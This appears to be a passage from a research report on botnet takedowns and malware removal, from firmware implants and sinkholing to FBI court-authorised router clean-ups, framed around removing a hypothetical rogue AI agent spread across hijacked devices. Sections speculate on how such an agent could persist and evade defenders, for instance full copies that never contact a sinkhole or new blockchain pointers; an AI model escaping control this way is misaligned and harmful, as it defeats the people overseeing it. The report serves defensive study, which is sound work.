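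Implants in disks or management controllers matter mainly for the servers that could run an agent's model, because most routers, cameras and TV boxes have neither a conventional disk nor a management controller. If defenders wiped such a server but left an infected management controller in place, the agent could use the controller to reinstall its software.

### How secure boot and signed firmware help

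Makers sign each version of their firmware with a secret key, and the device uses a matching public key to check that the firmware is genuine and unaltered. A device that accepts only signed updates will reject firmware that an attacker has modified. But the device runs this check only during an update, so an attacker who has broken into the running system may be able to avoid it by writing directly to storage.

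Secure boot checks a device's boot software every time the device starts. Code that nobody can change, usually built into the processor, verifies the first piece of boot code before running it. That piece then verifies the next, and so on until the operating system is running. If an attacker has altered any piece, its signature no longer matches and the device does not run it.

The protection depends on where the chain of checks begins. ESET points out that the PC feature called Secure Boot would not have stopped LoJax, because it starts by trusting the contents of the boot chip, where LoJax was stored. Intel has offered a check anchored in the hardware, called Boot Guard, since 2013. If properly configured, Boot Guard would have kept the implant from running by preventing the infected PC from starting, but the owner would still have needed someone to repair the boot code.

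Older devices lack secure boot because it has to be built into the hardware, and an update can't add it later. The NCSC notes that the firewalls infected with RayInitiator were models released in 2012 that did not check the signature on their early boot code. Cisco saw no successful infections on its models that had secure boot.

Secure boot protects only the software it checks. In September 2025, CISA wrote that secure boot on Cisco's newer Firepower firewalls would detect the kind of change RayInitiator made. Seven months later, it announced that Firestarter had infected Firepower firewalls without altering the boot code in that way. The maker also can't sign a device's settings in advance, because owners need to change them, so malware like VPNFilter's loader could persist in the settings even if all the firmware is genuine.

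### Why a device's own report is unreliable

An administrator normally checks a device by reading its logs or entering commands to list what is running. The device's own software produces the logs and the command output, so an attacker who controls that software can change both. Line Viper, the program that RayInitiator loaded, suppressed selected log messages and hid its recordings of network traffic from the command that should have listed them. Cisco found that the attackers also intercepted administrators' commands and crashed firewalls to prevent diagnosis.

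The same problem affected the search for Firestarter. Cisco published a command that looks for the implant's process by name, but warned that the name could change. A legitimate process with the same name also sometimes got stuck and caused false alarms. CyberScoop reports that CISA found the implant on a federal agency's firewall after network monitoring revealed suspicious connections. The evidence was in traffic that equipment other than the firewall could observe.

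A positive result from an infected device can still be useful, since an attacker has little reason to fake one, but a negative result is much weaker evidence. Copying the memory and examining it on another computer is more reliable, although the suspect device may still have to make the copy. Reading the storage chip with separate equipment avoids that problem but takes about as much work as reprogramming the chip.

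The table shows which remedies worked, or would be needed, in each case. Even the remote remedies require access to the device, and an implant may interfere with them.

| Layer | Documented case | Remedy | Can it be done remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Mirai | Restart | Often, by the owner or internet provider |
| Stored settings and files | VPNFilter's loader | New firmware; on some models a factory reset | Sometimes, mainly on routers that the provider manages |
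| Firmware image | Firestarter | Full reinstallation; unplugging also cleared it | Reinstallation sometimes; unplugging needs someone on site |
| Boot code of a PC | LoJax | Rewriting the chip or replacing the motherboard | Only if the maker's update rewrites the whole boot area |
| Boot code of a firewall | RayInitiator | Maker's update that removes the implant, then a reset and new passwords | The update, yes; the reset may need someone on site |
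| Disk controller | Equation Group's drive implant | Replacing the drive | No |
| Management chip | iLOBleed | Rewriting the chip or replacing the board | Not reliably, because the implant can block updates |

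## Cutting infected devices off from their commands

Cleaning devices one at a time is slow, so defenders facing a large botnet usually try to disrupt its command channel first. If they succeed, the malware stays on the devices but its operator can no longer direct it. Against a rogue agent, this would cut off the infected devices from the machine that runs the agent's model.

The method depends on how the infected devices find their instructions. Some contact a fixed server or domain name, which the authorities can seize. Others compute a new list of domain names every day, and defenders have to register those names before the operator does. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines pass instructions to each other, so defenders have to change each machine's list of peers. The best-documented operations against computed domains and peer lists involved Windows PCs, but the same techniques can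 apply to routers and cameras because they work on the traffic between machines.

### Seizing servers and domains

Malware that receives commands from a server needs a way to find that server. It may contain the server's IP address, or a domain name that it uses to look up the current address each time it connects. A domain name lets the operator move to a new server and point the name at it without changing anything on the infected devices.

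If the malware reaches its operator through a domain name, defenders can take over that name. Every domain ending, such as .com, has a registry, an organisation that keeps the master list of names with that ending. Investigators with a court order can have the registry point the operator's domain to a sinkhole, a server that records the infected devices' addresses and gives them no orders. If the malware uses a numerical address instead, the hosting company has to switch off the server or hand it over, or internet providers have to discard the traffic going to it.

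Closing even a small botnet can involve many countries. SocksEscort sold criminals access to hijacked home routers for about 16 years, until US and European authorities closed it in March 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* (2026), it had infected 369,000 devices over its lifetime but had only about 8,000 routers left that February. The operation to close it spanned nine countries, and Europol, the EU's police agency, seized 34 domains and 23 servers.

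In July 2026 the FBI and Google acted against a much larger network, NetNut. It was a residential proxy service, which sold access to households' internet connections so that customers' traffic seemed to come from those homes. Poireault (2026) reports in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that NetNut used more than two million devices, many of them off-brand Android TVs and streaming boxes. The authorities seized hundreds of domains, and Google closed the accounts that NetNut used to send commands.

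Google also did something most takedowns don't: it had Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, warn users and disable apps that contained NetNut's code. That helps on phones, but many of the cheapest TV boxes run uncertified versions of Android that lack Play Protect. Google estimated that the operation had taken millions of devices away from NetNut, but it published the estimate too early to show whether they would stay away. NetNut's main sales site, netnut.io, remained online for a time after the FBI's banner appeared on netnut.com. Security specialists attributed this to differences between registrars and jurisdictions, and said the command servers themselves were down.

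Craig Labovitz of Nokia's Deepfield team writes in *One year later* (2026) that after earlier takedowns of such services, proxy operators moved their command servers to other hosts and were back to their old levels within weeks.

Internet providers can also block traffic between their own customers and known command servers without seizing anything. One of Nokia's customers put about 200 such blocks on a border router and stopped about a terabit of outgoing malicious traffic. Labovitz notes that the devices stay infected but become inactive. Nokia sells a product that does this, so it has an interest in the result. A provider can use this method even if the server is in a country that won't cooperate, but it protects nobody outside that provider's network, and someone has to keep the list of servers up to date.

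### The takedown of March 2026

The largest recent test of seizure took place on 19 March 2026, when the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets at once. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had together infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers. The operators rented out the botnets for flooding attacks, some of which reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of the Mirai attack on Brian Krebs's blog in 2016. US investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police pursued the suspected operators.

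These botnets had already survived several attempts to disrupt them. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reported in January that the network company Lumen had blocked traffic to more than 550 of their command servers in four months. Kimwolf had also lost domains twice in December 2025. By early February, Unit 42 (2026), the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found a new version of Kimwolf. Its developers had responded to those losses by adding backup ways of reaching its servers. The operators were evidently learning from each takedown and adapting as fast as a small group of people could write code.

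Nokia, which took part in the March action, warned separately that the problem was wider than any one botnet. It described five linked operations around Aisuru that shared tools but could each keep running if another stopped (Nokia, 2026).

The table gives the number of attack commands that US court documents attribute to each botnet, and what has become of it since.

| Botnet | Attack commands before the seizure | Afterwards |
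|---|---|---|
| Aisuru | More than 200,000 | Its reported servers recovered, according to Censys |
| JackSkid | More than 90,000 | Its operator was still developing it in July |
| Kimwolf | More than 25,000 | Inactive by June, with smaller botnets in its place |
| Mossad | More than 1,000 | Unclear |

JackSkid's operator seems to have returned fastest. XLab's *Botnet Rising Star* (2026), published jointly with China's national response team, dates the first sample of the Dysphoria botnet to 25 March, six days after the seizure. That sample was a variant of JackSkid. By mid-July, Dysphoria had as many as 239,000 infected devices outside China online in a day. Nokia Deepfield (2026) then traced a group of related malware, including JackSkid, to a single operator, and some of the domains it named are also on XLab's list for Dysphoria. Most likely, the same operator lost one botnet in March and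 had another of more than 200,000 devices by July.

Kimwolf's operators, by contrast, have not come back. The seizure may not be the only reason, since an operator in custody can't rebuild the botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news site run by Brian Krebs, reports that a suspect it named in February now faces criminal charges in Canada and the United States.

Other criminals quickly took over the devices that Kimwolf had used. Kimwolf had spread through a flaw in proxy software that exposed devices inside people's home networks. The security firm Synthient published the flaw on 2 January, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that several other botnets then copied the technique. FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) describes a botnet that Nokia had found the day before the seizure. It had already taken over tens of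 thousands of Android TV devices and was deleting rival malware from them. Meyer's *The $30 Trojan horse* (2026) lists two more from the following nine days, one of which attacked at 2.6 terabits per second from 80,000 sources.

Aisuru had itself grown by taking over devices freed by the takedown of another botnet. In August 2025 US authorities took down RapperBot, a botnet of hijacked video recorders. According to the Google engineer Damian Menscher, quoted in Law in Action's *Overlords of the Internet*, as many as 95,000 devices became available, rival operators raced to claim them, and Aisuru got more than a quarter.

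By some measures, the March action still had lasting benefits. Labovitz found that the American share of residential proxy traffic fell sharply and stayed down, although Brazil made up much of the difference. More operators now compete for the same devices, so each controls fewer. The typical attack came from 20,000 to 30,000 devices, while earlier attacks had used hundreds of thousands.

Counts of large attacks are harder to interpret. Cloudflare (2026), in its report on the first half of the year, counted 805 attacks of more than 1 terabit per second between April and June, up from 130 in the previous three months. The count fell to 251 between July and September, and Cloudflare (2026) suggested in its next report that the March action might be the reason. This is doubtful, because the count rose sixfold straight after it, and even the lower figure is almost twice that of the first quarter.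 Attackers had also turned to methods that bounce traffic off ordinary servers, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of how many devices an operator controls.

Labovitz calls the outcome a hydra because the attacks continued, whoever was behind them. But for someone trying to remove one particular AI agent, an outcome like Kimwolf's would be a success. If criminals later hijacked the same TV boxes, that would be bad for the owners, but the agent would still have lost its footholds. JackSkid is the more worrying precedent because the same operator apparently returned. Police could arrest Kimwolf's alleged operator, whereas the nearest equivalent for an agent would be to find and shut down every machine running its model.

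### Registering the domains that malware will compute

If an operator relies on a single domain, one seizure can end the botnet. Some malware therefore contains a formula that turns the current date into a list of domain names. Every infected machine computes the same list on the same day and tries the names in turn. The operator runs the formula in advance, registers one of the names, and waits for the machines to connect. If defenders seize that name, the operator can register one from the next day's list.

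Every copy of the malware contains the formula, so researchers who take one apart can compute the same lists for any future date. They can then register the names first and point them at a sinkhole.

An early attempt showed how hard this is to sustain. In November 2008 internet providers disconnected the servers behind Srizbi, a huge spam botnet. Srizbi had a fallback of this type, which generated four new domain names every 72 hours. According to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*, the security company FireEye registered these names by itself for several weeks. When it stopped, the operators registered the next names and regained control of the botnet.

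Conficker, a worm that infected Windows PCs from late 2008, posed the same problem on a larger scale. Its early versions produced 500 names a day under eight domain endings. Researchers began by buying the names as ordinary customers. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) says that continuing to do so would have cost thousands of dollars a day for as long as the worm survived. In January 2009 security companies, registrars and the Shadowserver Foundation formed what became the Conficker Working Group. They worked with the registries, which could reserve the names directly, and with ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system.

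The sinkhole itself was simple. Zeigast explains in *Conficker Sinkhole* that the defenders set up three name servers for every domain, and these directed each infected machine to a specially built web server. The server sent nothing back, but the connection revealed the machine's address, which the defenders could pass on to people able to clean the machine.

The defenders could only use the sinkhole to keep infected machines waiting for commands. They couldn't order the worm to delete itself, because an infected machine accepted only files carrying the worm author's digital signature, as the encyclopedia article *Conficker worm* describes, and the defenders didn't have the key.

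Conficker's author responded within weeks. In early March 2009 researchers found a new version, usually called Conficker C, though Microsoft labelled it D. According to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009), it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 domain endings from 1 April. That was a hundred times as many names as before, but the endings caused at least as much trouble. Most of the new ones were country codes, such as .uk or .br, and a separate organisation runs each under its own rules, so ICANN's staff had to contact them one by one. According to the Conficker Working Group (2010), it had less than three weeks to arrange this with more than 100 countries.

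Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reports that nearly a million machines had by then updated to the new version. The defenders also had to block all 50,000 domain names every day, because the worm's author needed only one that they had missed.

The Working Group considered its success in blocking the names impressive, but Zeigast, whose organisation ran the sinkhole, wrote only of "some success" and said the new version had exposed weaknesses in the registries. ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

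Blocking domains closed only one of the routes, because Conficker C could also exchange files directly between infected machines. According to ICANN's chronology, another version became active on already infected machines in April 2009, and when it removed itself in May, it left the peer-to-peer network in place. The Working Group's claim that its biggest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet therefore needs some qualification, since new software reached some of the machines despite the blocking. But nobody is known to have used the botnet on anything like the scale defenders had feared.

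The Conficker Working Group said its biggest failure was not getting the infected computers cleaned, according to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*. Microsoft's security software was still detecting about 1.7 million of them in mid-2011. The estimated number was around 400,000 in 2015 and 500,000 in 2019, more than ten years after the defenders had begun to take over the domains.

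### Replacing a botnet's peer lists

A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize. Each infected machine keeps a list of some of the others and passes instructions along, so losing any single machine has little effect. To break up such a network, defenders have to insert false entries into the lists until they contain only the defenders' sinkholes.

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, was an important early case. Its infected machines mainly relayed commands to each other, with a fallback formula that generated 1,000 domain names a week. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes how the security company and its partners had to attack every channel at once at the end of May 2014, because the operator could have used any remaining channel to undo their work within hours. They spread their own peer list through the network, took over the domain names that the formula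 would generate, and helped to disable the operator's servers. The operation took months to prepare and isolated more than two million machines. In 2017, another operation used the same kind of peer list manipulation against the Kelihos botnet.

The most recent example is Sality, which had been spreading among Windows PCs since 2003. On 31 August 2026 CrowdStrike, the FBI and others cut its operator off from more than 15,000 infected machines. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how they did it.

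The backbone of the network was what CrowdStrike calls super peers, infected machines that others could reach directly from the internet. Each Sality machine stored a limited list of super peers and checked every 40 minutes whether they still responded. Those that did gained reputation, while those that repeatedly failed to respond lost it and were eventually removed from the list.

CrowdStrike used this routine maintenance to attack the botnet. It manipulated the messages exchanged during the check so that machines treated their entries for real super peers as invalid and removed them. It then added the addresses of its own sinkholes to the emptied lists. A PC that stays on makes the check 36 times a day, which gave CrowdStrike many chances to do this. CrowdStrike started with the super peers because instructions could not travel far once they were cut off.

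Most infected machines were behind a firewall or a router that blocks incoming connections, so CrowdStrike couldn't contact them. It had to wait for each machine to contact a sinkhole during its own maintenance check, which would happen sooner or later. The sinkhole then cleared the machine's list and left it isolated. The same approach would matter for household devices. According to Meyer, today's infected TV boxes mostly sit behind home routers and can only make outgoing connections, unlike the exposed cameras and routers of the Mirai years.

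Machines infected with Sality could still use instructions they had already received, which were often just lists of web addresses from which to download a program. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says US agencies seized the US domains involved, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe.

CrowdStrike gives two reasons why the operation worked. The first is that Sality did not authenticate its peers. Any machine that was publicly reachable and answered in the right format counted as a member, so the sinkholes could join as easily as an infected PC. The programs that Sality delivered were digitally signed, so defenders could not forge its instructions, but they could still stop the instructions from arriving because the membership list was unprotected.

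The other reason is that the operator couldn't correct this. Sality spreads by attaching itself to program files, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, probably resulting in two smaller botnets. The protocol therefore kept its 20-year-old flaws, and CrowdStrike could study them without worrying that they would change.

Defenders could not count on either condition with a rogue agent. Modern software routinely checks the identity of peers, and an agent able to write code might replace a flawed protocol while defenders were still studying it. Disrupting Sality was hard even with a fixed target. CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner called it the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. Police announced no arrests, and it is unclear whether the operator will try to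 build a replacement.

### Instructions hidden in public services

Some operators now post the address of their current server on a public service that they don't own and that defenders can't easily shut down. The malware looks for the address there. VPNFilter did this in a simple form by hiding the address in pictures on Photobucket, but Photobucket could delete the pictures.

Glassworm, a botnet that infected software developers' computers, used services that are harder to shut down. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes four channels. The operators wrote server addresses into notes attached to transactions on Solana, a blockchain whose public record is copied across many computers, and nobody can delete those notes. They also used the distributed index of BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, which has no central machine either. The malware could read the titles of Google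 Calendar events as well. Ordinary rented servers delivered the malicious programs themselves.

Each channel could replace another, so CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation acted against all of them at once, at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. Infected machines have since connected to an address that CrowdStrike controls. CrowdStrike did not explain in its announcement how it neutralised the blockchain and BitTorrent channels, so it is hard to judge whether the method would work again, although there are good reasons not to publish it.

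Botnets on small devices have adopted the same idea. Kimwolf and Dysphoria both looked up their servers through blockchain-based naming systems. XLab found that Dysphoria also began using some of its infected devices as relays in late June, so the addresses that looked like command servers belonged to other victims and hid the real servers.

A blockchain entry can't be removed, but it usually holds only a pointer, and the commands themselves have to come from a machine. Glassworm used a rented server. For an AI agent's footholds, it would be the machine running the model, which is probably easier to find than a server that sends a few kilobytes of instructions. The agent could still write a new pointer to another machine after losing the first.

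### What isolation leaves running

None of these operations removed the malware. CrowdStrike told organisations to clean any machine still connecting to its Sality or Glassworm sinkholes. Labovitz wrote in June that most home devices in the proxy networks remained compromised, and that other attackers had by then installed their own backdoors. A court order to seize a server does not generally allow investigators to change victims' devices, which requires separate authority.

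How much harm an isolated machine can do depends on how much the malware relies on its operator. GameOver Zeus had been installing Cryptolocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. Cryptolocker had to get an encryption key from its server before it could lock any files, so sinkholing its domains prevented new damage. Sality's main payload for the past eight years instead watched for cryptocurrency addresses that the user copied and replaced them with the operator's. CrowdStrike warns that programs already installed remain active, and this one presumably needs no further orders to keep diverting payments.

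Isolation may not stop the spread either. Sality spreads through infected files on shared folders and removable drives without any action by its operator. Devices infected with Mirai also searched for new victims on their own, though they needed a working server to complete an infection.

Defenders also have to keep the sinkhole running. If they give up the domains while infected machines still try to contact them, someone else can register the names, as happened with Srizbi. This work can last many years if nobody cleans the devices, and operators sometimes return anyway. Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, reports that the Mirai descendant Moobot was active in August 2026, more than two years after a court-authorised operation against it.

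The effect on a rogue agent would depend on what the devices hold. Devices that only relay traffic or wait for commands would become idle, like most of the machines in these botnets. A full copy of the agent needs no commands, so breaking a command channel would not stop it.

A full copy of the agent would also be missing from the defenders' records. A sinkhole finds infected devices because they connect to it for commands. A full copy doesn't need to contact anyone, so defenders could take over every domain and peer list the agent had ever used and still not learn where that copy was.

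## Removing malware from other people's devices under court order

To remove malware remotely, authorities have to send commands to infected routers and computers whose owners are usually innocent and unaware of the infection. Doing this without permission would generally be a crime. For example, Canada's intelligence service needed a judge's approval to clean household devices in 2024 because wiping data on someone else's device is mischief under the Criminal Code (The Hacker News, 2026).

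Most of the public record of these operations is American. In 2011 a US court let the FBI pause malware on victims' computers but not delete it. Courts have since approved deleting malware, and later changing the settings on people's routers. The Justice Department has published several of the FBI's sworn applications, in which agents explain what they wanted to do and why they thought it was legal.

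### The legal tools

Investigators can seize a server or a domain name with an ordinary seizure warrant. The judge must find probable cause, which the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, explains as a fair probability that the item is connected with a crime and is in the place investigators want to search. Investigators don't have to show that this is more likely than not. The warrant must also describe the place and the items specifically.

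Prosecutors can also seek a civil injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, under two federal laws that cover certain kinds of fraud and the illegal interception of communications. Under the fraud law, a judge can order whatever is needed to prevent "continuing and substantial injury". In the GameOver Zeus case of 2014, prosecutors used a warrant to seize the servers and an injunction to make the domain registries redirect the botnet's traffic. Companies can also sue, as Microsoft did over the Trickbot botnet in 2020. But neither federal law covers a botnet that doesn't defraud anyone or intercept communications. A bill introduced in the 2021–2022 Congress would have extended the fraud law to anyone who damages at least 100 computers within a year.

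Neither tool gives investigators a clear right to search the victims' machines. For that they need a search warrant, and until 2016 the rules made one almost useless against a botnet. With few exceptions, a judge could authorise searches only within the judge's own district (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Proposed Changes to Rule 41*, 2016). In 2013 a judge refused the FBI a remote search, partly because nobody knew where the computer was (Lerner, *A Warrant to Hack*, 2016). Five months later the Justice Department proposed changing the rule for hidden computers and for botnets. It argued in *Ensuring Botnets Are Not “Too Big to Investigate”* that investigators of a nationwide botnet would otherwise have to file identical applications in all 94 federal districts at once.

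Since December 2016, Rule 41 has let one judge authorise a remote search of infected computers across the country. To use this rule, the FBI must be investigating a violation of the part of the federal hacking law that covers damage to computers, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts. The law defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of a system or its data. The FBI therefore treats installing malware without authorisation as damage, even if the device still works normally.

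Officers normally have to carry out a warrant within 14 days, so a long operation needs a series of warrants. Afterwards, they must make "reasonable efforts" to tell the owner, by any means likely to reach them. A judge can let officers delay this notice for 30 days, or longer if the facts justify it, because early publicity might prompt the attackers to change their malware. In practice, the FBI posts a notice on its website and asks internet providers to contact their customers.

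The rule lets agents "seize or copy" stored information but does not mention deleting it. The Justice Department addressed this gap in its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, filed in December 2023 against the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers. In it, an FBI agent argued that the government could lawfully take the routers away because the attackers had made them instruments of their crimes, and that deleting the malware remotely was a less intrusive form of seizure. The agent added that the owners' innocence made no difference, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision that police may search the property of people they don't suspect.

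The argument has some merit, since few owners would prefer to have an FBI agent take their router. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of seizure, because the FBI ends up with at most a copy of the malware. Judges decide on warrant applications without hearing from an opposing side, so nobody argued for a narrower reading.

### From stopping malware to deleting it

Coreflood was a botnet of more than two million Windows PCs that stole banking passwords. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut issued seizure warrants for its servers and domains, and an order letting the government run a replacement server. This server sent Coreflood's own stop command to infected PCs in the United States when they contacted it. Daily contacts from US machines fell from almost 800,000 to fewer than 100,000 in about ten days, partly because stopped copies of the malware no longer contacted the server.

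The stop command didn't delete Coreflood. The malware started again whenever the PC restarted, so the command had to be sent again. The FBI deleted the malware only where owners agreed in writing. By June 2011 it had sent an uninstall command to about 19,000 computers belonging to about two dozen organisations and other identifiable victims. Asking for consent worked when one organisation could consent for hundreds of machines, but it would be far slower with households that each own one router.

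The FBI was still cautious when it used the amended rule against Kelihos, a peer-to-peer botnet, in 2017. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*, Peterson (2017) asked to send infected computers a list that would keep them from contacting the botnet's command machines. The warrant allowed agents to collect only internet addresses and routing information, and barred them from taking any content or cutting a victim's computer off from the internet.

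Four years later, the FBI deleted malicious files from private servers without asking the owners. Attackers had broken into Microsoft Exchange mail servers through flaws Microsoft didn't yet know about, and left small programs called web shells so they could return. By one estimate, they had hacked the servers of at least 60,000 Microsoft customers worldwide. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March 2021, and the FBI and CISA then urged owners to act, but many of the web shells were still in place at the end of March.

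*Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (Lowery and McIntyre, 2021) released the FBI's application. In it, the FBI argued that most of the remaining victims were unlikely to remove the web shells, because the files were hard to find or the owners lacked technical skill. Agents would use the attackers' password to enter each web shell, copy it as evidence and order the server to delete it. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert on it. The warrant did not let them repair the flaws, so an owner who had not installed Microsoft's update could be hacked again the same way.

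The same reasoning applies even more strongly to small devices. If a company's staff can't find a malicious file on their own mail server, the owner of a router has little chance of finding one on the router.

### Routers and other network devices

The Cyclops Blink operation of March 2022 removed malware from only a few of the infected firewalls. The botnet, which belonged to Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, consisted of thousands of infected devices and a smaller group of hijacked firewalls that passed commands to the rest. WatchGuard, which made most of the devices, had already released a tool to find and remove the malware on 23 February. Owners fixed thousands of devices, but by mid-March most of those originally infected were still infected.

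The Justice Department then obtained a warrant covering only the firewalls that the GRU used to control the other infected devices. Agents copied the malware from these firewalls, removed it and closed the ports that gave the GRU access. An owner could reopen the ports by restarting the firewall. The FBI never communicated with the thousands of other infected devices, which still had the malware but could no longer receive commands through those firewalls.

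The KV botnet operation went further by deleting malware from a botnet's ordinary members. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had used the botnet to hide its attacks on US infrastructure. Most of the infected routers were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. In December 2023, agents sent a command that only infected routers would answer and used the replies to list those in the United States. They then sent the malware's own delete command. According to a second, less redacted Justice Department affidavit, they also blocked the traffic the botnet used, stopped its private communication channel, and, where some malware remained, made it communicate only with itself.

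The FBI tested the delete command on every type of Cisco and Netgear router it had found in the botnet. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking* puts the number of routers in the hundreds and says the operation did not affect their legitimate functions. But restarting a router, which would have cleared the malware anyway, undid the FBI's protective settings. A cleaned router still worked after a restart, but it was as vulnerable as before the operation.

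Reversibility made the operation easier to defend in court, because owners could choose to undo the FBI's changes. It is a serious weakness when the aim is to remove an agent permanently, because a power cut could restart every router in a neighbourhood and undo the changes without any owner choosing to. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that Volt Typhoon was rebuilding the botnet on the same kinds of old routers.

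In January 2024 the FBI made longer-lasting changes to infected Ubiquiti routers. Criminals had installed Moobot, a descendant of Mirai, on routers that still had their factory passwords, and the GRU had then added its own files to use the routers for spying. The Justice Department put the number of routers at hundreds, while the head of the FBI's Boston office said there were more than a thousand in the United States and elsewhere. Agents used Moobot to copy and delete the stolen and malicious files. They also changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management, and temporarily recorded routing information to detect any GRU attempt to interfere.

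The owner could reverse the new rules by logging in from inside the home or by doing a factory reset, but a reset also restored the factory password that had let the attackers in originally. Blocking remote management presumably also locked out any owner who used it legitimately. That seems justified to keep out the GRU, but the FBI had now disabled a normal feature of the product as well as malicious code. Trend Micro later found that the criminals had moved some of the infected routers to new servers.

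The most recent router operation, announced in April 2026, dealt with altered settings rather than a malicious program. The GRU had broken into thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide and changed where they looked up internet addresses. When someone in a targeted household or office tried to reach a site such as Microsoft's webmail, the router could send them to a GRU server that collected passwords and emails. The Justice Department says agents restored the settings and blocked the GRU's means of access on routers in more than 23 US states, but it does not say how many routers. Owners can reverse the agents' changes with the reset button or on the router's settings page.

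Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that "sounding the alarm wasn't enough" and that the operation was meant to harden the routers. Hardening is a broader aim than removing evidence of a crime, and it is more useful against an agent that can write new malware to replace what is removed, because the agent still needs a way into the router.

### Operations on a larger scale

The KV and Moobot operations each dealt with hundreds of routers. In September 2024 the FBI acted against Raptor Train, a botnet of over 200,000 routers, cameras, video recorders and storage devices in the United States and abroad. A Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group, ran it and let customers control chosen devices through an online menu. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the FBI took over the company's command infrastructure and used it to send disabling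 commands to the malware. The FBI could reach so many devices because the company had already built a system for commanding them all at once.

The operators tried to stop the FBI by flooding its servers with traffic. When this failed, they tried to move the botnet to a backup system, but the FBI blocked the move. TweakTown's *FBI scares Chinese government-linked botnet operators into burning down their own network* quotes Christopher Wray, the bureau's director at the time, as saying that the operators then gave up and destroyed their new infrastructure. SC Media describes the malware as a variant of Mirai that sat in the devices' memory. The disabling commands did not repair whatever flaw had let it in.

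The PlugX case shows how long a clean-up can take when investigators have to wait for each infected machine to contact a server. The Justice Department attributes this version of PlugX, a spying program, to a Chinese group called Mustang Panda. It infected Windows PCs through USB sticks, and each copy contacted the same fixed internet address. French police had gained access to the server at that address, and the French security company Sekoia had identified a built-in command that made the malware delete itself.

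According to the Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the command removed the files that PlugX had created and the entry that launched it at start-up, then stopped PlugX and deleted it. The FBI confirmed in tests that the command didn't affect legitimate files. Whenever an infected PC in the United States contacted the French server, the server sent the command. A PC that was switched off didn't receive it until it was next on and connected.

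The FBI needed nine warrants, from 28 August 2024 to 3 January 2025, to delete PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. More than 45,000 US IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can appear under many addresses over a year, so the share of infections removed can't be worked out from these figures. The FBI told the court in December 2024 that numerous infected PCs remained and that it was still cleaning them at a steady rate. The deletion was permanent, but an infected USB stick could infect the same PC again.

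Investigators used deletion much more sparingly in the latest case. The Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), published on 12 November, reports that investigators removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, including hacked websites, and seized the US domains that criminals used to deliver and control it. Gootloader has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and ransomware gangs used it in attacks on at least 44 US victims. The Shadowserver Foundation is helping internet providers and national response teams find infected systems and warn their owners. US courts have become willing to approve broader operations over the years, but prosecutors still request narrower ones when cleaning a few servers might be enough.

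The table compares the American operations. None of the Justice Department's announcements counts reinfections, so the last column relies partly on other evidence.

| Operation | Devices | What the authorities did | Could the owner undo it? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | More than 2 million PCs worldwide | Paused the malware; deleted it from about 19,000 PCs with consent | A restart ended the pause | No known return |
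| Cyclops Blink, 2022 | A small group of command firewalls; thousands of others left alone | Deleted malware and closed ports | Yes, the ports, by restarting | The other devices stayed open to attack |
| KV botnet, 2023 | Hundreds of US routers | Deleted malware and blocked the botnet's traffic | Yes, the blocks, by restarting | Operators were rebuilding by late 2024 |
| GRU's Moobot network, 2024 | Hundreds of US routers | Deleted files and blocked remote management | Yes, the block, by a reset or in the settings | Criminals kept some routers; Moobot was active in 2026 |
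| Raptor Train, 2024 | More than 200,000 worldwide | Sent disabling commands | Not made public | Operators abandoned their new servers |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Deleted malware | No | Infected USB sticks could bring it back |
| GRU's TP-Link network, 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states | Restored settings and closed the way in | Yes, by a reset or in the settings | No public count |
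| Gootloader, 2026 | More than 100 servers | Deleted malware and seized domains | Not made public | Too recent to judge |

### Clean-ups led from other countries

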